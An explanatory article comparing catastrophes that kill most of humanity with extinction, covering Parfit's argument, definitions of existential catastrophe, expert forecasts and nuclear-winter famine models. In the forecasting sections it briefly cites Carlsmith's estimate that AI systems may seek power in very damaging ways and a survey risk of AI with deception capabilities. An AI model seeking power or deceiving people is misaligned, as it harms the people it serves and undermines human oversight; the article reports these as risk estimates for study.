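# Catastrophes short of human extinction: how mass death and suffering are weighed against humanity's long-run prospects

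## The comparison and the terms it uses

A non-extinction catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. A large nuclear war and an engineered pandemic are the standard examples. Philosophers and risk researchers compare such disasters with human extinction, the death of every human being, because the answer affects how much effort should go into preventing extinction and how much into preventing or recovering from catastrophes short of it.

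Most of the modern discussion goes back to the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit assumed that a war killing 99% of people would be worse than peace, and that extinction would be worse still. He was interested in the size of these two steps. He thought most people would call the step from peace to 99% dead the bigger one, and if deaths are the measure, they are plainly right. In a world of 8 billion people, a war that kills 99% causes 7.92 billion deaths and leaves 80 million people alive. Extinction would add those 80 million deaths, one ninety-ninth as many.

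Parfit nevertheless believed that the step from 99% to 100% was very much greater, because of how long humanity's future could be. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes his argument at length. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were compressed into one day, everything so far would take up less than a second. The 80 million survivors could be the ancestors of nearly everyone who will ever live, and if they died too, none of those descendants would exist.

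Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, estimated that if a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for a billion years, there could be about 10^16 lives of normal length, more than a million times the number of people alive today. He regards the figure as conservative because it leaves out space settlement and any future minds that run on computers.

The argument assumes that the survivors recover, meaning that population, industry and prospects return to the path expected without the catastrophe. If their descendants instead stayed at 80 million for the whole billion years, they would number only 8% of the billion people in Bostrom's sum. The war would then have destroyed 92% of the future and extinction would take only the remaining 8%, which reverses Parfit's ordering. Alexandrie and Eden press this point with standard population models in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*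 (2025). The argument also assumes that future lives count as a good thing. Someone who cares only about the people alive when the war breaks out would compare only the war's 7.92 billion deaths with the 80 million more that extinction would add.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. Their middle outcome killed 80% of people, so the two steps differed less in deaths than in Parfit's version. Among British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater. The share was 50% in a group reminded that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and go on to a long future, and 77% in a group also told that this future would be better than today in every conceivable way. In an American sample, the share was 19% with no prompt and 67%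 with the utopian future. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what people picture happening after the catastrophe, though nearly a quarter of the British participants who were told about both recovery and utopia still thought the first 80% of the deaths mattered more.

### Expected value, and whose lives count

Nobody knows whether survivors would recover or how long humanity would last without the catastrophe. Analysts usually handle this uncertainty by calculating expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, which has an expected value of 100 lives and so, by this reasoning, is better than saving one life for certain.

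An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, even tiny changes in the risk of one matter. Bostrom calculates that lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. His "maxipok" rule of thumb is to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

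The useful measure for disasters short of extinction is the long-run loss, which is the share of the future's expected value that the disaster removes, with extinction set at 1. A war from which humanity is sure to recover fully has a long-run loss close to 0, however many people it kills. In these terms, Parfit claimed that a war that kills 99% of people has a long-run loss well below one half.

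All of this arithmetic presupposes something like the total view, on which an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, whoever has it and whenever they live. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only for how they affect particular people, which here mostly means people alive now, and no one is harmed by never coming to exist. Parfit (2017) rejected such principles as "deeply mistaken" because they imply that a world with no people would not be worse, since there would be no one for whom it was worse, and that nobody would have acted wrongly if everybody chose to have no children and so ended human history.

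People who hold a person-affecting view can still consider extinction a very great disaster. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths (the world's population when it was written), and that even fairly small reductions in its likelihood could be worth funding for that reason alone. But on this view the last 1% does not carry the huge extra weight that Parfit gave it.

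Suffering-focused views, which give preventing suffering special priority over creating happiness, upset the comparison differently. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that very strong versions are less likely to support the conclusion that early extinction would be bad. If it would not be bad, extinction may not be the worst outcome on Parfit's list. Ordinary people also disagree about whether extinction would be bad. In one of the American surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 69% said that extinction within the next hundred years would be a bad outcome, 25% said neither good nor bad, and 6.5% said good.

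### Technologies that are dangerous to adopt and dangerous to delay

Parfit's nuclear war has nothing to be said for it. Many of the technologies that worry risk researchers are different, because people want them for good reasons, and going without them also costs lives. Two terms help here. Transition risk is the one-off danger of introducing a powerful technology. Background risk is the danger that continues each year while the technology is delayed or absent. (The vocabulary varies. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has "step risk" where Toby Ord, the author of *The Precipice*, has "transition risk".)

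Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the distinction to artificial intelligence that far surpasses human abilities. Some critics liken building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient might die during surgery, but without it faces a small daily risk of death that accumulates. A better surgeon may be available next year, which is a reason to wait, but the patient might not survive until then.

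The daily risk to humanity is about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year. Over thirteen years, that adds up to some 800 million deaths, as many as in a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. No technology would prevent all of these deaths, and any estimate of how many a given technology would prevent is a guess. But an analyst who counts only the transition risk leaves out a very large number of deaths.

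How much that number matters depends on the moral view. Bostrom's paper takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. On the total view, if the future lasts a billion years and its value is spread evenly, a ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of that value. The delay would be worth accepting if it cut existential risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point. Other risks still matter in this calculation, because humanity could destroy itself by other means during the delay, and Bostrom thinks well-designed AI could help to counter new bioweapons and avoid wars.

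### How large a catastrophe has to be

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom sorts risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from personal (one person) through local and global to trans-generational (numerous generations) and pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations). The three grades of severity are imperceptible (barely noticeable), endurable (causing significant damage without ruining people's quality of life), and crushing (causing death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life). Probability can be added as a third axis. Existential risks are those that are pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity.

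Parfit's 99% war is certainly crushing, but its scope is harder to determine because it depends on whether the survivors rebuild. The war is a trans-generational disaster if they rebuild within a few centuries, but with the same death toll it is pan-generational, and therefore existential, if they never do.

Bostrom lists four kinds of existential catastrophe, and only one of them is extinction. The one nearest to Parfit's war is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, his term for something close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that is feasible. It includes "unrecovered collapse" and also "recurrent collapse", an endless cycle of ruin and rebuilding. Civilisational collapse in general means a large, lasting loss of population, industry, institutions and technical capacity across most of the world. Bostrom's own expectation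 is that people would eventually rebuild even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse owes an account of why they would not. (In two other kinds, humanity does reach maturity but in a dismally flawed form, or reaches it and later ruins its prospects.)

Forecasters mostly count deaths, because they cannot wait centuries to see which category a disaster belongs in. *Extinction of the human species* notes that the broader term "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition, so each study sets its own threshold.

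The lowest of three prominent thresholds comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked about catastrophes that leave over 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, dead within five years, counting only people alive when the five years began. Ordinary deaths, at 170,000 a day, already amount to nearly 4% of humanity over five years, so it matters whether a forecaster counts every death in the period or only those the catastrophe causes.

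Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) defines "civilizational devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts more than a decade. An economic disaster could qualify with comparatively few deaths. Bostrom was examining whether some future invention might make devastation almost certain unless states adopted drastic measures, such as far more intrusive surveillance or stronger global government. He set the threshold well below extinction because he reasoned that people who dislike those measures might still accept them to avoid a nuclear holocaust, even one that humanity would survive.

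In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley set a much higher threshold. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, more than 60% of humanity. As they point out, no such event has ever happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from how often it has happened in the past.

A disaster that killed a billion people would meet the 10% threshold but fall far short of the 5 billion threshold. It would meet Bostrom's standard only if the world economy also halved for more than a decade, or if the damage were as bad in some other way. Forecasts that use different thresholds therefore estimate different things. All three thresholds are minimums with no upper limit, so extinction meets every one. If a forecaster gives 10% to a catastrophe above some threshold and 3% to extinction, the probability of a non-extinction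 catastrophe is 7%.

### When a collapse counts as existential

None of those thresholds depends on recovery, which was central to Parfit's argument. Recovery does matter to whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe, but researchers have not agreed on how to define that term.

Defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone is too narrow. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and makes rebellion impossible through mass surveillance. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage came when the regime became inescapable. This is an example of lock-in, the point at which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change.

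Bostrom's definition is harder to apply if the prisoners of that regime have a slight chance of escape, because it requires an existential catastrophe to destroy humanity's potential permanently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that either verdict sounds wrong. It seems absurd to deny that the takeover is existential when people should try to avoid it for exactly the same reasons as a takeover with no escape, but calling it existential becomes very odd if humanity does later get free. Shulman and Thornley hold that a catastrophe was not existential if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. Ord's own book uses a looser definition. In a passage reproduced in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he includes collapses that leave "some remote chance of recovery" and says that he leaves the thresholds vague.

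Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, surveys definitions of existential catastrophe based on the value actually lost, the expected value lost, or the potential lost. Each definition has drawbacks.

A definition by value actually lost is simple, but nobody can be sure at the time that an event meets it, since a dictatorship that looks permanent may turn out to be short-lived. The definition can also cover ordinary acts. Suppose that helping a stranger across the road changes, through a long chain of accidents, which people are born later, and that one of them sets up a permanent tyranny. Helping the stranger then counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not a fatal objection, since nobody could have foreseen the tyranny and the classification doesn't affect how people should treat strangers.

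The literature more often uses "potential", but the term is hard to define. If it means the best future that remains possible, almost nothing destroys it. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is still open, so potential in this sense has hardly fallen, yet the concept is meant to cover exactly this kind of event. Weighting the possible futures by their probabilities solves the problem, but potential then means the same thing as expected value.

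Greaves therefore prefers to define the term by expected value directly. An event qualifies if it brings about a permanent drop in humanity's expected value and the drop is a large fraction of the total. She measures the fraction against immediate, painless extinction, which gives the long-run loss a formula. Let A be the expected value of the future without the event, C the expected value with it, and X the expected value if humanity went extinct at once. Then

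L = (A − C) / (A − X)

and the event is existential if L is above some bar. Greaves suggests 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable.

To determine what an event "brings about", Greaves compares what would happen if the event took place with what would happen otherwise, and ignores what the event merely reveals. For example, if a dictatorship is already permanent but only its inner circle knows, everyone else should expect a much worse future once they find out, even though the discovery has made nothing worse.

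The definition makes a large difference for a collapse from which humanity has an even chance of recovering. In a simple example, the future is worth 100 without the collapse, 0 if humanity goes extinct, 100 if it recovers, and 4 if it never recovers and lives on in small numbers at subsistence level. The expected value after the collapse is half of 100 plus half of 4, or 52, so the long-run loss is 0.48 of the value without the collapse.

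| Definition | Is the collapse existential? |
|---|---|
| Most of the value actually lost | Yes if recovery fails, no if it succeeds; nobody can tell at the time |
| More than 90% of expected value lost | No |
| More than 50% of expected value lost | No, but only just |
| Potential lost, as the best future still possible | No, because full recovery is still possible |

With the threshold at 50%, a small change in the estimates can change whether a collapse counts as existential. If a recovered civilisation were worth 90 instead of 100, the expected value after the collapse would be 47 and the long-run loss would be 0.53, so the same collapse would be existential. No one can estimate these quantities precisely enough to distinguish a loss of 0.48 from one of 0.53.

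Suppose that centuries after the collapse, the last realistic hope of recovery disappears. Expected value drops from 52 to 4, a loss of 92% of what was left. On the expected-value approach, losing that hope is an existential catastrophe even with the bar at 90%, although the collapse that killed billions was not. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this sort of sequence. They also use the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future, as a successful recovery would.

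Convergence Analysis would reserve "existential" for the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential and call lesser lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes". It warns that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant. The warning is needed because a yes-or-no label leaves out the size of the loss, which decisions depend on. Suppose a collapse is ten times as likely as extinction. If its long-run loss is 0.48, where extinction is 1, it reduces the future's expected value by nearly five times as much as extinction does, whether or not it is classed as existential. If its long-run loss is 0.01, the reduction is a tenth as large as that from extinction.

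## Estimating how likely a catastrophe is

The ten-to-one ratio in the last example was invented. Real ratios are hard to estimate without a record of such disasters, so most of the figures in use are the judgments of experts and experienced forecasters.

### Current forecasts

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute questions about AI every month. It had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In the panel's ninth survey wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. It put the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions.

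The institute asked for separate answers depending on how fast AI improves up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities for a catastrophe caused by AI:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
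| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. The institute also calculated the share of total risk each person attributed to AI. The median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Dividing the slow scenario's median AI risk of 2% by 30% suggests a total risk of about 7%, though dividing one median by another need not give the median total.

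Each of these figures assumes a scenario, so none is an overall probability. The choice of scenario changes the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fivefold, and the probability of one by 2030 more than twelvefold. Forecasters also disagreed within each scenario. Some doubted that an AI disaster would ever kill 800 million people, because they expected smaller accidents to push governments into acting first. Others thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it.

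A second panel gave numbers that look far more alarming. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The survey ran for three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if organisations carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. If governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

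"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy. The other panel's threshold for deaths was 800 times higher, and here an expert could count a purely financial disaster. For comparison, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high answers can pull up. They warn against adding the 24 figures together, because the catastrophes are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts how likely at least one was.

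The institute's own panel also gave much higher probabilities when the threshold for harm was low. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

### Working from the historical record

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened before. Pandemics have the longest record. Williams, who wrote up the biological results of a 2022 forecasting tournament, found that teams most often put the annual base rate for a pathogen killing over 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35%. Over the 78 years to 2100, that compounds to a 20% to 24% chance.

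The teams disagreed about which centuries to count and how far to trust the evidence from the older ones. Most forecasters then adjusted the historical rate downward because medicine and disease surveillance have improved. One team pointed out that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no previous exposure to the disease, as smallpox did in the Americas. In a connected world, a comparable death toll would require a pathogen that is new to everyone.

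That record is for disasters that kill 1% of humanity. To estimate the chance of one that kills 10%, analysts can fit a curve to the smaller events and extend it. The usual choice is a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x, given that it exceeds some smaller size m, is

P(size > x) = (m / x)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly large events become rare. If a pandemic has a 0.3% chance of occurring each year, one that kills ten times as many people has a 7% chance of occurring by 2100 if α is 0.5, 2.3% if α is 1, and 0.2% if α is 2. The probability varies thirtyfold across that range, and history contains few very large disasters from which to estimate α. A power law also has no upper limit, so it gives some probability to pandemics that kill more people than exist. Near the top of the scale, the death toll depends on whether anyone remains for the disease to reach, and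 smaller outbreaks provide little evidence about that.

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, had the same difficulty with solar storms. A fit to recent storm data gives a 0.7% chance per decade of a storm as large as the one in 1859. A simple rule based on the time since 1859 gives about 11%. The group then had to guess the chance that such a storm would kill a million people, and could not say whether it was nearer one in 10 or one in 10,000.

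The risk from nuclear war is even harder to estimate, because the most obvious base rate is zero. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most forecasters in the 2022 tournament used that rate, since the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than a tenth of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years. Still others excluded the Second World War as exceptional, which again gave zero. One team reported that these choices changed the final probability by a factor of ten or more.

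A disaster that has never happened may still happen, and Laplace's rule of succession is one way to estimate the chance. If something has not happened in n years, the rule gives a chance of m / (n + m + 1) that it will happen in the next m years. After 77 years without the disaster, the chance that it will happen in the next 78 is exactly one half. The rule gives the same answer for any disaster that has not occurred since 1945, however implausible, so it is of little use without further evidence about how the disaster could come about.

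Near misses are one source of such evidence. Some forecasters listed the false alarms and crises of the Cold War and guessed the chance that each would have ended in nuclear war. If there were ten incidents and each had a 1% chance of escalating, the overall risk was about 10%; if each had a 10% chance, it was about 65%. The forecasters had no agreed way to choose between such figures or to decide which incidents belonged on the list, and some incidents may still be classified. These estimates also cover only the chance of nuclear war. To kill 800 million people, a war would have to involve a great many warheads aimed at cities or cause a severe nuclear winter.

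For technologies with no history, analysts break the route to disaster into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that powerful, goal-directed AI systems become feasible by 2070, an 80% chance of strong incentives to deploy them, a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and a 65% chance that some systems then seek power in very damaging ways. Each figure assumes the steps before it, and their product is about 14%. Slightly underestimating every step makes the product much too low, and the method leaves out any route that nobody thought of. Samotsvety's forecasters listed every calamity they could think of, then gave a 21% chance that something not on the list would kill over a million people in a single year within the next decade.

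### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to combine these methods was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Over four stages, they made forecasts alone, joined teams, wrote up their reasons, argued, and revised their forecasts.

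The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for the distant questions it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a technique called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for persuasive explanations. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly and good short-term stand-ins are hard to find.

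The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall median forecasts for 2100. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. A catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The breakdown by hazard combines figures from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results, with figures from the institute's account of the nuclear results. The last column shows the chance of extinction divided by the chance of catastrophe.

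| Hazard, by 2100 | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
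| Other natural causes | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 8.6% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |
| Any cause | All experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the organisers did not want participants working out in writing how to cause a plague. Participants answered the "any cause" question separately, so the rows do not add up to that figure. The superforecasters' extinction estimates for the named hazards add up to 0.47%, less than half of their estimate for any cause.

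The difference between the two columns is the chance of a catastrophe that leaves survivors, which is 14% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. Experts therefore thought that about 70% of catastrophes would leave at least 5,000 people alive in 2100, and superforecasters about 89%. These last two figures are ratios of group medians, so they may not match any single forecaster's view.

The share of catastrophes that would end in human extinction varies widely by hazard. By the superforecasters' figures, about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would do so, compared with more than one in six AI catastrophes. Forecasters reasoned that a nuclear war would mostly strike the northern hemisphere and would spare remote islands and the Arctic. Nuclear experts gave twice the superforecasters' probability of a nuclear catastrophe but more than seven times their probability of extinction. The institute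 suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

### How far to trust the numbers

The estimates are least reliable for very small probabilities. In a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about whether the difference came from the format or from the very unlikely examples that accompanied it. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's own participants, who were more used to thinking about probability, but nobody had tested them. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director,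 acknowledged that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events. This problem affects the extinction estimates more than the catastrophe estimates, and the error carries over into the survival ratios.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that in four months of discussion neither side persuaded the other to change its forecasts much. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question. The worried group began at about 25% for human extinction from AI by 2100 and the sceptics at 0.1%. They then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should change their minds. They expected even the best question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Much of their dispute was about timing, and they nearly agreed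 about the next thousand years. Over that period, the worried group gave 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes that included extinction and the loss of at least half of humanity together with a large fall in wellbeing.

The experts who took part may also have been unrepresentative. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19% of superforecasters. Seven of the 14 biology experts who answered the opening survey answered the closing one. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risk probably worry about it more than their colleagues do, which would make the expert medians too high as a guide to expert opinion.

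The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that have since been resolved. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The superforecasters made their low estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe in the same months as these forecasts, so it is reasonable to discount it.

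Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple forecast of no change. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be cheaper and carbon capture to be more widespread than they turned out to be. The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and views about long-run risk. People who were good at reciprocal scoring did give lower risks, but their scores may only reflect that superforecasters are a small community whose members know one another's opinions. Track records therefore can't yet be used to choose between the superforecasters' estimate of 9% and the experts' 20%.

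### Spotting a figure that mixes thresholds

A larger catastrophe can never be more likely than a smaller one that includes it, and a longer period can only add to the risk. Published estimates that appear to break these rules are usually estimates of different things. The MIT panel's 21.5% for a single AI risk within five years is higher than the other panel's 15% for every cause of catastrophe by 2100. The experts on the two panels may well differ in outlook, but the MIT panel's death threshold was 800 times lower and financial losses could also qualify, which could account for the whole discrepancy. Saeri and colleagues also make this comparison, noting that the 2022 tournament's forecasts for AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from only 0.01% to 0.35%.

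Even in a careful table, a reader who skips the notes can mistake what an estimate measures. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's 14% beside the tournament's forecasts of AI killing a tenth of humanity, but explains in a footnote that Carlsmith was estimating the chance of damage on the order of a trillion dollars. Toby Ord's figures, which economists have used in cost-benefit analysis, are for existential catastrophe by 2120, which includes permanent collapses and dictatorships that leave billions alive. Forecasts for different causes can also be confused. In the 2024 interview, Karger at one point gave 6% and 1% as the two groups' forecasts of extinction from AI, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause. The AI figures are 3% and 0.38%.

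## Estimating the deaths and whether survivors would die out

Forecasting a nuclear catastrophe requires estimating both the chance of a war and the number of people it would kill. Climate and crop scientists have worked on estimating the death toll since the 1980s. They estimate that most of the deaths would be from starvation, many of them in countries that took no part in the fighting.

### From warheads to famine

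Scientists call the mechanism nuclear winter. Bombs set cities on fire, and the fires send up soot. Rain and settling clear soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but if the fires are intense enough, some of it reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. There it can stay for years, spread around the globe and block sunlight. The land then cools, rainfall declines and crops fail.

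In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues modelled how soot from nuclear wars could cause famine. They took six amounts of soot from earlier studies of possible wars and ran each through a climate model. They used the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight to model four staple crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and the ocean fish catch. The five smaller wars are between India and Pakistan. In the largest, warheads hit the United States, Russia, China, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

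| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Direct deaths from the blasts | People without food by the end of year two | Share of population without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
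| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

A 15-kiloton warhead is about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The last column divides by 6.7 billion, the 2010 population of the countries in the study.

For its hunger figures, Xia's team assumes that people eat all stored food in the first year, countries stop trading food, and half the grain that now feeds animals goes to people instead. It also assumes that each country then gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many of its people as it can and nothing to the rest, whom the team expects to starve.

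Even the smallest war would cut the calories from these crops by an average of 7% over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since United Nations records began in 1961. In the largest war, average temperatures over farmland would fall by up to 14.8°C. The whole planet was about 5°C colder than now in the last ice age. Crop calories would fall by around 90% three to four years after the war, and fish could not fill the gap, because the wild ocean catch supplies only about 0.5% of the calories people eat. In most countries, fewer than a quarter of people would live to the end of the second year. Australia and New Zealand would fare much better, though Xia's team thinks they would probably see an influx of refugees.

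Five of the six wars pass the forecasters' 10% threshold for a catastrophe, but only if famine deaths are included. The blasts in the largest war kill 360 million people, or about 5% of the population. Adding famine deaths to blast deaths counts some people twice, because the team did not subtract the bomb victims from the number who need food. Even with this double counting, the total for the largest war is 5.7 billion deaths, which leaves about a billion people alive.

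### The dispute over soot

Those famine deaths all depend on how much soot the fires produce and how widely it spreads. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, compares Xia's figures with the work of Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who predict less soot, a smaller spread and therefore milder consequences. If they are right, even a war between the United States and Russia might kill fewer than 800 million people, unless radiation or the breakdown of trade and medicine killed many more.

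Critics of the Los Alamos work say that it simulates the wrong kind of fire. The simulated fire advances in a line, as most forest fires do, but the Hiroshima fire started in many places at once and burned far more intensely. The simulation also leaves out secondary ignitions, such as those from broken gas lines, which fed the fire at Hiroshima. A commenter collected these objections in the discussion of a 2020 analysis by Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether humanity could survive a collapse.

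Hiroshima may also be a poor guide to how a modern city would burn. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review requested by Congress, warns that building materials, city layouts and fire standards have changed since the historical urban fires. It finds large uncertainties at every step. A blast can put out flames as well as start them, and nobody knows how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings. Another major unknown is how much of the soot rain would wash out on the way up. It is also hard to model how high the smoke from a burning city would rise, which largely determines whether the soot lasts for weeks or years.

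Wildfires provide some evidence about that last step. Smoke from the Canadian fires of 2017 and the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it higher, and it lasted for many months. This supports the theory about how soot behaves in the stratosphere. It is little evidence of how much soot a burning city would send there, because those fires delivered at most 20,000 tonnes, and Xia's smallest scenario has 250 times as much.

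The Academies' committee did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. It proposed four wars for future studies to model, using 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's stockpiles could supply. The largest war in Xia's study, with 4,400 warheads, is still more than twice the size of the committee's largest.

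Halving the number of warheads would not necessarily halve the soot, however, because the soot per warhead depends on the targets. In Xia's scenarios, 500 warheads of 100 kilotons in South Asia produce about 94,000 tonnes of soot each, while 4,400 warheads of the same size aimed mainly at richer countries produce 34,000 tonnes each. At those rates, the committee's 2,000 warheads could produce between 68 million and 188 million tonnes. The estimate of 5 billion deaths therefore applies to one particular war, even if Xia's methods are sound. The National Academies recommend that US agencies support projects in which several teams model the same war and compare results, which would at least show how much of their disagreement is about the physics and how much is about the scenario.

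### What trade and emergency food could change

For the middle-sized wars, what governments do with food matters as much as the soot. In the war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people go without food if countries stop trading. Yet Xia's team calculates that the same harvest could keep everyone alive if people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared the food equally across the world. No one expects sharing on that scale. Even in 2020, when the world grew more than enough food for everybody, between 720 million and 811 million people were undernourished. But export bans and hoarding would cause a large part of the famine deaths in such a war, and governments could in principle agree in advance to avoid both.

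In the largest war, the average food supply falls by 77%, so sharing it equally would leave everyone with less than half of the study's minimum ration. Eating everything that households now throw away would reduce the number of people without food only from 5.3 billion to 5.1 billion.

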